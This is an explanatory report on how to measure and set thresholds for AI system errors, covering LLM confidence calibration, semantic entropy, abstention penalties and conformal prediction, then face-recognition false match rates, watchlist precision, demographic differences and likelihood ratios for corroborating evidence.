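Five of the 15 models did worse than that guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but a tie to three decimal places is weak evidence for this. Their human volunteer's result is better evidence that accuracy and calibration can differ. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, against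 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but still scored 0.105 by being less confident about the wrong answers.

Calibration matters most at high confidence because people act on confident answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence on a scale that went up to five. The three best calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average errors of 0.12 to 0.13. At the top confidence level, however, their errors were 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Accepting every answer at that level would have been reasonable for GPT-5.2 on these proofs but unsafe for most of the other models.

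*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on a quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 97.8%, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. A user who saw only the confidence figures could not have told which model was more accurate.

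Sánchez also gave six leading models 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents. The models either received only the documents that contained the answer or had to find them in the full set. All six were less accurate when they had to search, by 4 to 18 percentage points, and their stated confidence did not reliably identify the wrong answers. The study is small, its single author works for a company in the field, and an audit showed that some conclusions depended on how the grading software marked answers. But searching a large file for a few relevant pages is closer to an investigator's work than answering from a page somebody has already found, so confidence measured on the easier task may not carry over to an investigation.

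### Disagreement among repeated answers

If a witness gives a different date each time, a detective will doubt all the dates. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied this idea to language models. Their method asks a model the same question several times, usually ten, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second program checks. The spread of the answers over the groups is the semantic entropy. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the simple version of the formula,

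*H* = −Σ *p_k* log *p_k*,

where *p_k* is the share of answers in group *k*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If seven agree, two give a second answer and one gives a third, *H* is 0.80 with natural logarithms. If all ten differ, it is 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of question sets and models from before 2024. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy based on token probabilities, and 0.687 for a detector the researchers had trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The trained detector did worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which makes it less vulnerable to this kind of distribution shift.

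For longer texts, the researchers broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A hospital could in principle check a drafted note this way, but each sentence would need many extra runs. The program can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a launch date as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", it treated them as different and raised a false alarm.

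The method detects arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that recur however the user phrases the question, so a claim that a product "detects confabulations" is unclear unless the term is defined.

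### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Consistent errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) ran Llama 3 8B ten times on each question from a standard reading dataset. For about 12% of the model's fabrications, all ten outputs were identical, so their entropy was zero. The proposed fix is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure, so that the detector has disagreement to measure.

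*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined errors on questions whose answers the models had learned. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy, which is how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Mistral's models produced more fabrications with high certainty at the lower temperature. A vendor that lowers the temperature to get steadier outputs therefore also makes disagreement between answers a weaker warning of error.

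*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) shows how a model can be wrong, consistent and apparently well sourced at once. Hintsanen built a gate that blocked an answer if its combined score on three measures was too low: agreement among three runs, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied documents. On ten questions with two contradictory sources, the gate let through seven answers each from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that the models should have withheld. The models picked one source and repeated it, so their answers were consistent and matched words in the documents. The test used only ten such questions and older models, but contradictory sources are normal in intelligence files and patient records.

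In the same test, an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient caught all ten conflicts, but it also made both models decline one of ten answerable questions. The two checks failed on different questions, which is a reason to combine them.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", and it is easy to install because it requires no retraining. Such a gate will stop a drug dose that changes from run to run, but it will let through a wrong dose that the model repeats every time, and clinicians may trust that dose more because it passed.

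### The penalty for a wrong answer

Even a perfect confidence figure doesn't settle when a system should answer. That depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Let a right answer score 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it scores

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

on average. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t* and solve for *L*, and the penalty that makes it right to answer only above confidence *t* is

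*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The implied penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply with the confidence threshold. An agency that accepts names from a system only at 90% confidence or higher has in effect decided that a wrong name is nine times as bad as a right name is good. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift. The second error is more harmful, and it is most harmful when the invented limit is too high.

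This kind of scoring rule removes the reward for guessing that ordinary accuracy tests create. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule does not give a model its own chance of being right, *p*. The rule can therefore fail because the model misjudges *p*, or because it judges *p* well but does not apply *t*.

In February 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the factual questions of SimpleQA after telling them the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

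Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated errors in estimating confidence from failures to act on it in 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon also told the models the probability that a given answer was correct, so they did not have to estimate it. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

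Larger models do better, but still not well. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's decisions to abstain depended mainly on its confidence. It abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, and its abstention rate rose gradually as confidence fell. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even though the stated threshold was only 10%. A high abstention rate can therefore look like caution when the model is only reacting to the wording of the prompt.

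Engineers can instead apply the threshold in separate software, so that the model no longer decides whether to answer. Moon did this with recalibrated P(True) values. Raising the threshold then could not increase the number of answers, and at a threshold of 50% the results were better than when the models themselves chose when to abstain. But the calibration data for that result came from the questions in the test. When the values were calibrated on one collection of trivia questions and applied to another, the external threshold did worse than the simple "I abstain" line at 75%.

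### Fewer errors, fewer answers

Abstention reduces errors but also reduces coverage, the share of cases that the system answers. The SimpleQA experiment measured this trade-off in models that were among the leaders in early 2026. It included a simple successor to semantic entropy, in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer only if the model judged that they did. The table is calculated from the published scores for runs whose prompts did not mention a scoring rule.

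| | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Wrong share of answers given, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, which improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point. But between 13% and 37% of the answers that passed the check were still wrong (last column), mostly, it seems, because the model had made the same mistake twice. SimpleQA is designed to be hard, and the models answered it without a tuned set-up, so these rates are not estimates of how the models would perform in a clinic.

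A lower error rate can also come from abstaining at random or on nearly everything. Zong and colleagues therefore asked models for a best guess after every abstention, to measure how many right answers they had withheld. When GPT-5 mini was told to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 29%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 22%. But it gave only 47% of the answers it would have got right. Selecting 56% of the questions by the model's stated confidence kept 82% of the right answers, with an error rate of 32%.

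Some of the tested prompts combined a request for confidence, announced rewards and penalties, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With GPT-5 mini, the full prompt led to slightly more errors than a plain confidence threshold at the same coverage (36% against 32%). It did better than the threshold on the other two models. Prompting can change which questions a model declines, but a buyer would have to test a prompt on the model in use.

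### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a cutoff that guarantees a limit on how often the output omits the correct answer, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. For example, a hospital with software that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis on a scan could set that limit at 1% of cases.

1. Staff collect 999 scans with confirmed diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
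2. For each scan, they subtract the probability that the software gave the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the truth looked unlikely to the software.
3. They sort the 999 results from smallest to largest and take the one at position (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new scan, the software lists every diagnosis whose result is no higher than the cutoff.

If the 990th smallest result is 0.97, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 3%. For a scan with 80% for pneumonia, 15% for heart failure, 4% for a blood clot and 1% for a tumour, it would list the first three. The hospital might let the software report single-diagnosis lists and send longer ones to a doctor.

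If the new scan comes from the same source as the 999 others, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the results are ranked together. The true diagnosis is on the list if the result takes one of the first 990 places, which has a 99% chance of happening. This guarantee holds even if the software is poor, but poor software gives long lists, and software that gave every diagnosis the same probability would list them all.

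The number of calibration cases limits how low an error rate the hospital can guarantee. With fewer than 99 cases, it can guarantee a 1% error rate only by listing every possible answer. Even with 999, the 1% is an average over the sets of scans the hospital might have collected. For 95% of such sets, the actual error rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

The 1% error rate is also an average over patients. If one group makes up 5% of patients, the true diagnosis could be missing for 20% of that group and for nobody else, and the overall error rate would still be 1%. Calibrating separately for each group solves this for groups that the hospital has identified in advance and for which it has at least 99 confirmed cases. No such method can guarantee a 99% chance of including the true diagnosis for a particular patient, whose scan may be unlike all the others.

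The guarantee also doesn't cover the single-diagnosis lists on their own, which a busy hospital would most like to use without review. Suppose the software produces one list for each of 10,000 scans, 100 lists omit the true diagnosis, and 2,000 lists contain a single diagnosis. If all 100 errors are among those 2,000, the software is wrong in 5% of the cases it decides alone. Zong and colleagues describe a rule that controls this rate directly. It uses questions with known answers to calculate an upper limit for the share of wrong answers above each candidate threshold, and accepts a threshold only if the limit is low enough.

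Both approaches assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Under distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds, though the lists are still labelled 99%. Both also need calibration cases with known outcomes, which police forces and armies often lack.

### When no answer is also costly

The penalty rule scores a withheld answer as zero, which leaves out what happens to the case afterwards. In an emergency, someone still has to act without the answer. A doctor treating an unconscious patient has to do something, and an air-defence crew may have seconds to decide whether an approaching object is a missile.

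The rule can take this into account. If no answer costs *k* points, answering is better when *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) is greater than −*k*, which means when

*p* > (*L* − *k*)/(1 + *L*).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, assuming abstaining loses nothing. If abstaining loses 4 points, that threshold falls to 50%. If abstaining is as bad as being wrong, the system should always give its best guess. The objection is therefore right about a fixed threshold, and a vendor who sets 90% for every use has ignored it.

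The size of *k* depends on what people would do without the output. The doctor still has her training and a standard treatment for unconscious patients, so withholding an answer loses only what a right answer would have added. Zong and colleagues give a legal example. If the deadline for a lawsuit is close and you can't afford a lawyer, a friend who has just filed a similar case in the same court might reasonably tell you the date, but an answer from somebody who has only watched courtroom dramas is not worth having, however urgent the question. An army that holds off attacking a building can usually attack it later, but it can't undo a strike on the wrong one. The air-defence crew doesn't have the option of waiting, so the same army may need a low threshold for its air-defence system and a very high one for a system used to target buildings.

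A system can also give its best guess and mark it as doubtful, which works if people heed the warning. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that it may be better to withhold such answers from users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

Kalai and colleagues are right that a model can avoid fabrication by abstaining, but it may then leave some answerable questions unanswered, as Imamura's theorem shows for parts of mathematics. Imamura also considers a program that need not stop. It could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time, answer when it found either, and so eventually settle every question that can be settled. But a user who was still waiting could not tell whether the answer would come in a minute or never, so such a program would be no help in an emergency.

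Most questions in a hospital or a police station are nothing like Imamura's, and the practical difficulty is the errors a model makes with high confidence. A confidence threshold that excluded every error would have to be higher than the model's confidence in its most confident mistake, and few right answers may be left above it. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the questions, and about 12% of those answers were still wrong.

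## Error rates in identification

The chance that a model names the wrong person depends partly on how many people it could have named. A face recognition program that almost never confuses two particular people may still pick out an innocent person when it compares one photograph with millions of others.

### Checking an identity and searching for one

At an automatic passport gate, software checks a traveller's claimed identity by comparing their face with the photograph in the passport. This single comparison is called verification. Detectives with a picture of an unknown thief have no claimed identity to check, so their software compares the picture (the probe) with every photograph in a database (the gallery). This is called identification, and a gallery of *N* photographs requires *N* comparisons.

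The main error rates differ in what they are a share of.

| Rate | Errors | Out of all |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | Wrong matches | Comparisons between two different people |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches that still return a match above the threshold | Searches for people who are not in the gallery |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches that fail to return the person | Searches for people who are in the gallery |

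Suppose testers run 1,000 searches for people in a gallery of 10,000 photographs and another 1,000 for people who are not in it. If the software fails to find 20 of the people in the gallery, the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is 2%. If three of the searches for absent people each return one wrong match, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.3%. Those three errors came from ten million comparisons, so the false match rate is 0.00003%. A vendor can accurately advertise any of these three figures.

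With a live camera, each passer-by counts as one search. British test reports usually give the percentage of people in the gallery whom the system finds, which is 100% minus the FNIR.

### How false matches grow with the gallery

A false match rate of one in a million is very good for a passport gate, but in a large search the errors add up. Let *f* be the false match rate. A comparison with the wrong person then has a 1 − *f* chance of correctly producing no match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that *N* of them all produce no match is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

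1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ.

When *f* is one in a million and *N* is one million, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. Such a search produces one false match on average, but some produce several and 37% produce none.

| Photographs in the gallery | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
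| 19 million | 19 | Almost 100% |

The database in the last row is about the size of the UK's Police National Database, which holds photographs taken of people in custody. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, police and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. To keep the chance of a false match in each search to 1%, *f* would have to be about one in 1.9 billion.

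When *Nf* is small, the chance of a false match is roughly *Nf*, so it grows in proportion to the gallery. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, used this to estimate the error rates of live police cameras. He worked for the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, and tested NEC's software on video from London and Cardiff. Volunteers walked past the cameras about 4,000 times, and the software compared them with 178,000 photographs of other people. At the default threshold of 0.6, it raised a false alert on 0.30% of these walks. For a watchlist of 10,000, Mansfield divided that by 17.8 and got 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. For one of 1,000, the estimate is 1 in 60,000.

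Real systems depart from the formula because the comparisons in a search are not independent. They all use the same probe, and some faces and some blurred pictures resemble many others. In Mansfield's test, a threshold of 0.62 led to two false alerts, both for the same person. At 0.60 there were 12, caused by seven people. When errors cluster like this, fewer searches produce a false match than the average false match rate would suggest, but those that do are more likely to return several wrong people. Clustering can also make the estimate for a short watchlist, obtained by dividing by 17.8, slightly too low, because someone with five lookalikes on the long list could still trigger an alert if only one of them were on the short list.

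The FPIR also depends on who is in the gallery. False candidates usually have the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe, so adding a million women to a gallery has little effect on the FPIR in a search for a man. Relatives are especially hard to tell apart. With photographs taken on a phone, a threshold of 0.66 would have removed every false match in Mansfield's test except those between a pair of identical twins. Some software also adjusts its scores to the gallery, which can keep the FPIR fairly steady as the gallery grows. The formula therefore gives only a rough idea of the FPIR, and a buyer needs one measured on a gallery like its own.

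### Base rates and precision

Even a low false positive identification rate (FPIR) can produce mostly false alerts when few of the people who pass a camera are on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 10 of them are on the watchlist, the software catches 90% of those, and 0.1% of the others trigger an alert. That gives 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. If officers stopped everyone the software flagged, they would wrongly stop about 11 people for each person on the watchlist.

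In general, if π is the base rate (the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist), *t* the share of them whom the software catches and *e* the FPIR,

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*e*).

The 0.1% rate is plausible. The campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia used it when criticising live face recognition, as IT Brief Australia reported, and London's police measured roughly the same rate with NEC's earlier software in trials between 2016 and 2019. The next table uses the same 100,000 passers-by and 90% detection rate but adds the two lower rates that Mansfield estimated for the newer version.

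| FPIR | False alerts | Precision with 10 wanted people | Precision with 100 wanted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 17 | 35% | 84% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 2 | 84% | 98% |

The same calculation applies to any search for something rare, including software that looks for a few missile launchers among thousands of lorries.

Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition cameras on and near marked vehicles in 2026, with a watchlist of around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports interim results of 8 incorrect alerts in more than 905,000 scans. The police published this as an error rate of 0.0009%, calculated over all scans, but 3.8% of the 209 alerts were wrong.

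The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports the final results of the trial, which ended on October 31. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, of which 9 were incorrect. The table gives those nine errors as a share of three totals. The number of comparisons is based on the assumption that the watchlist has one photograph of each person.

| Nine wrong alerts out of | Error rate |
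|---|---|
| About 5.5 billion comparisons | 1 in 610 million |
| 1,380,882 faces scanned | 1 in 153,000, or 0.00065% |
| 292 alerts | 1 in 32, or 3.1% |

The police again publicised false alerts as a share of faces scanned, which shows how unlikely a passer-by is to trigger one. An officer deciding whether to approach someone needs to know what share of alerts are false.

A precision of 97% is still very good, and it came mainly from the low rate of false alerts. The crowds did not contain unusually many people on the watchlist, since there was one correct alert for about every 4,900 faces. If the FPIR had been 0.1%, the cameras would have raised about 1,400 false alerts and precision would have been 17%.

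That precision might not hold where fewer of the people scanned are on the watchlist. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised only 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces. The Western Australia Police Force does not give the number of wrong alerts at the show, but at the trial's average rate per face scanned, one or two of the 15 would have been wrong, or about 10%.

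The police describe their threshold as conservative, but the published results omit the number of people on the watchlist who passed unnoticed. The results therefore include a precision but no false negative identification rate (FNIR).

Short trials provide less evidence about rare errors. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, immigration officers at the Welsh port of Holyhead had no false alerts among about 7,500 faces in November 2025. Their target rate of 0.1% would have produced seven or eight, so the system probably did better than that. But a rate of 1 in 6,000 would have produced only about one, so the trial can't show whether the true rate is near that or much lower. A longer police trial in Croydon, south London, provides stronger evidence, with one false alert among 470,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout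 arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

### Searches that always return somebody

A live camera system raises no alert when nobody scores above the threshold, but searches for an unknown suspect often have no threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, uses "identification" for a search with a threshold and "investigation" for one without. An investigative search returns a fixed number of the most similar faces in the gallery, however weak the resemblance.

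If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% no matter how good the software is. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, which develops such software, states that the human reviewer must then reject every candidate. A bigger gallery makes this harder, because the closest lookalike among 19 million photographs will usually resemble the culprit more than the closest among 1,000.

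The chance that the top candidate is the culprit is the share of culprits who are in the gallery multiplied by the chance that the software ranks those culprits first. If 30% of culprits are in the gallery, 70% of top candidates are wrong even with perfect software. This is easy to overlook when a test reports a success rate near 100%. The Home Office states that, at the setting police use, the software used on the Police National Database returns a match in over 99% of searches where the true match is in the gallery.

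Software also usually gives each candidate a similarity score. These scores are not probabilities, but police can easily report a score of 0.85 as an "85 percent match." Developers choose their own scales, and in a British test one program's scores for true matches ran from 3,981 to 18,922.

Even with the same software and threshold, the chance that a match is right depends on how likely the person was to be in the gallery of photographs being searched. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that police use on the Police National Database, with a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. At a threshold of 0.85, the software found 97.4% of the people who were in the gallery and returned somebody in 0.2% of searches for people who were not. If half of all culprits are in the gallery, a match above that threshold has a 99.8% chance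 of being right. The chance falls to 83% if 1 in 100 culprits is in the gallery, and to 33% if 1 in 1,000 is. These figures are for good photographs, and worse ones could change them considerably.

### How thresholds change differences between groups

The same threshold can also give very different error rates for different groups. In a 2019 test, NIST set each threshold to produce a chosen FPIR for white men and then measured the rate for other groups. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics* describes significant differences in how accurately some algorithms matched women and people with darker skin.

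The National Physical Laboratory measured such differences in the Cognitec software using photographs of 401 volunteers, who were film extras and police cadets. The gallery had equal numbers of men and women, and of Asian, Black and white people. The columns for the six groups show the FPIR.

| Threshold | People in gallery found | FPIR, everyone | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
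|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, almost one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a false match, while no search for a white man did. Black men had a much lower rate than Asian men or women at that threshold, so neither ethnicity nor sex alone explains the pattern. Rates also differed by age, with 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

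At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives in any group, but it missed 13.1% of the Black people in the gallery, 8.7% of the white people and 2.1% of the Asian people. The choice of threshold for this software therefore determined which groups had more of each kind of error. The Home Office reports a hit rate of over 99% for the setting police use. In the table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower are consistent with that rate, and at those thresholds the groups' false positive rates differ widely.

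A false positive from a live camera may lead police to stop the person walking past, while one from a detective's photograph search harms someone in the gallery who looks like the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be wrongly matched in photograph searches if the faces police searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of the wrong top candidates, though they made up 7% of arrests. White men would be 29%, though they made up 69% of arrests. The test gallery had equal numbers from each group, so the shares would differ in the real database.

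Removing the threshold would make the shares less unequal but would harm more people in every group. Without a threshold, the top candidate would be an Asian man in 19% of searches for someone not in the gallery. With the threshold of 0.70, only 13% of such searches would return anyone, so the top candidate would be an Asian man in about 3.5% of all such searches.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same photographs, no false candidate scored above 3,051 and no true match scored below 3,981. Any threshold between these scores produced no errors for any group.

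Error rates differed between demographic groups at thresholds outside the gap. When the threshold was low enough for an overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 5%, the FPIR was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. It was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. When the threshold was high enough to miss 5% of the people in the gallery, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 1.7% of Asian men.

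Results from live cameras were similar. In Mansfield's test, 33 volunteers triggered false alerts at a threshold of 0.56. Twenty-two were Black, eight were Asian and three were white, although white volunteers accounted for 45% of the walks past the cameras. None of the seven people who triggered false alerts at 0.60 was white. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at that setting, but seven people are too few to rule one out. He recommends a threshold of 0.6 or above.

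The cameras found 83% of Black women on the watchlist and 90% of everyone else. This gap narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), which does not rule out a real difference. Some differences had little to do with how the software compares faces. On the most crowded day, the cameras found 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the view. Many of the volunteers that day were teenage cadets, which helps explain why the system did worst with people under 21.

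The choice of threshold also matters when reading a short summary of a test. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups for software from the company Corsight at thresholds of 55 and 63. The laboratory also considered a threshold of 50, but the summary does not include the same finding for it.

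### Better software and good photographs

Developers argue, with good evidence, that errors have fallen sharply. NEC's earlier software found about 72% of people on the watchlist in live trials and had an FPIR of about 1 in 1,000 with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 people. The version Mansfield tested found 89% and had an estimated FPIR of 1 in 6,000 with a longer watchlist of 10,000.

NIST's results also support the developers. NIST tests companies' software on photographs that the companies have not seen. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the main collection as 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people. IDEMIA (2022) reported that its software ranked the right person first 99.88% of the time in a search of 12 million people with no threshold. Adding a threshold makes the test stricter, because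 a true match with too low a score then counts as a miss. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech, 2024) reports that NEC's software had an FNIR of 0.15% at a fixed FPIR in NIST's July 2024 results.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest face recognition software came first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including a search of 12 million people. On visa and border photographs, it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't include absolute error rates, so a 40% reduction could be from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

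Error rates are much higher when the photographs are worse, for example when they show a face from the side. Paravision's *Performance Assessment* (2020) describes the company's software as the best in NIST's March 2020 test of matching a side view of a face to a frontal photograph. The software still missed 39% of the people in the gallery at an FPIR of 0.1%, 18% at 1%, and 11% at 10%. The closest competitors had nearly twice the error rate. Software has improved since 2020, so these numbers should not be applied to current products.

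The choice of test photographs can change the measured error rate even when the software stays the same. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports that measured miss rates fell for every algorithm after NIST removed side views and stray faces from its mugshot collection in 2021. Even with mugshots, NIST found in 2019 that similarity scores could not separate true matches from false ones for at least 5% of images. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes the separate evaluation NIST now has for people who are not cooperating with the camera.

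The photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Cognitec and Idemia software were also good. If a picture was out of focus or the volunteer's eyes were shut, the photographer generally took another. Each volunteer's photographs were taken within a day or two of each other, so the tests could not measure how well the software works when a custody photograph is ten years old. Mansfield used the same photographs to test NEC's software on still images and got a perfect result, but warned that it might not hold for poorer photographs.

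Police usually search with images from security cameras, phones, doorbells, dashboard cameras and social media. This distribution shift affects thresholds as well as accuracy. The National Physical Laboratory notes that image quality can change the scores of both true and false matches, so police may need a different threshold for poor images. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may be narrower or absent for a blurred face in a doorbell video.

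The Police National Database is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery. The Idemia test produced no false positives in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. If the true FPIR were 1 in 4,000, that many independent searches would still have more than a one-in-three chance of producing none. Under the simple formula, the same rate would rise to about 2.6% with 19 million photographs. The searches used only 401 faces, so they were not independent, and the absence of errors is even weaker evidence of a low FPIR. A higher threshold could lower the FPIR, but police would have to test it on the larger gallery to learn how many true matches they would lose.

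Police may also be using older software than the version in a developer's latest results. Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that Cognitec had released the tested version, 5.5, in 2020. The company had since reached version 5.9, and NIST's tests had recorded improvements between the two. Police were still using version 5.5 when the laboratory published its results, so the older error rates were the relevant ones for people in their database, although the improvements are a fair defence of Cognitec's current product.

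## Independent evidence after a machine match

Even good face recognition software sometimes returns the wrong person, so police need other evidence before they arrest anyone it identifies. How much that evidence adds depends on whether it could have come out differently if the match was wrong. A witness who picks out the same man because he looks like the thief adds little, since the software returned him for the same reason. A time sheet that shows where he was that day adds more, because it doesn't depend on what he looks like.

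### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance means odds of 1:1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4:1. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Let *G* mean that the matched man is guilty, *M* that the software matched him, and *E* a further piece of evidence. Then

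odds after both = odds before × P(*M* | *G*) / P(*M* | not *G*) × P(*E* | *G*, *M*) / P(*E* | not *G*, *M*).

The *M* in the last fraction is easy to forget, but it means the detective has to ask how often *E* would turn up among innocent people whom the software has matched, not among innocent people in general. If *M* changes neither probability in that fraction, *E* is independent of the match in the sense that matters here, called conditional independence.

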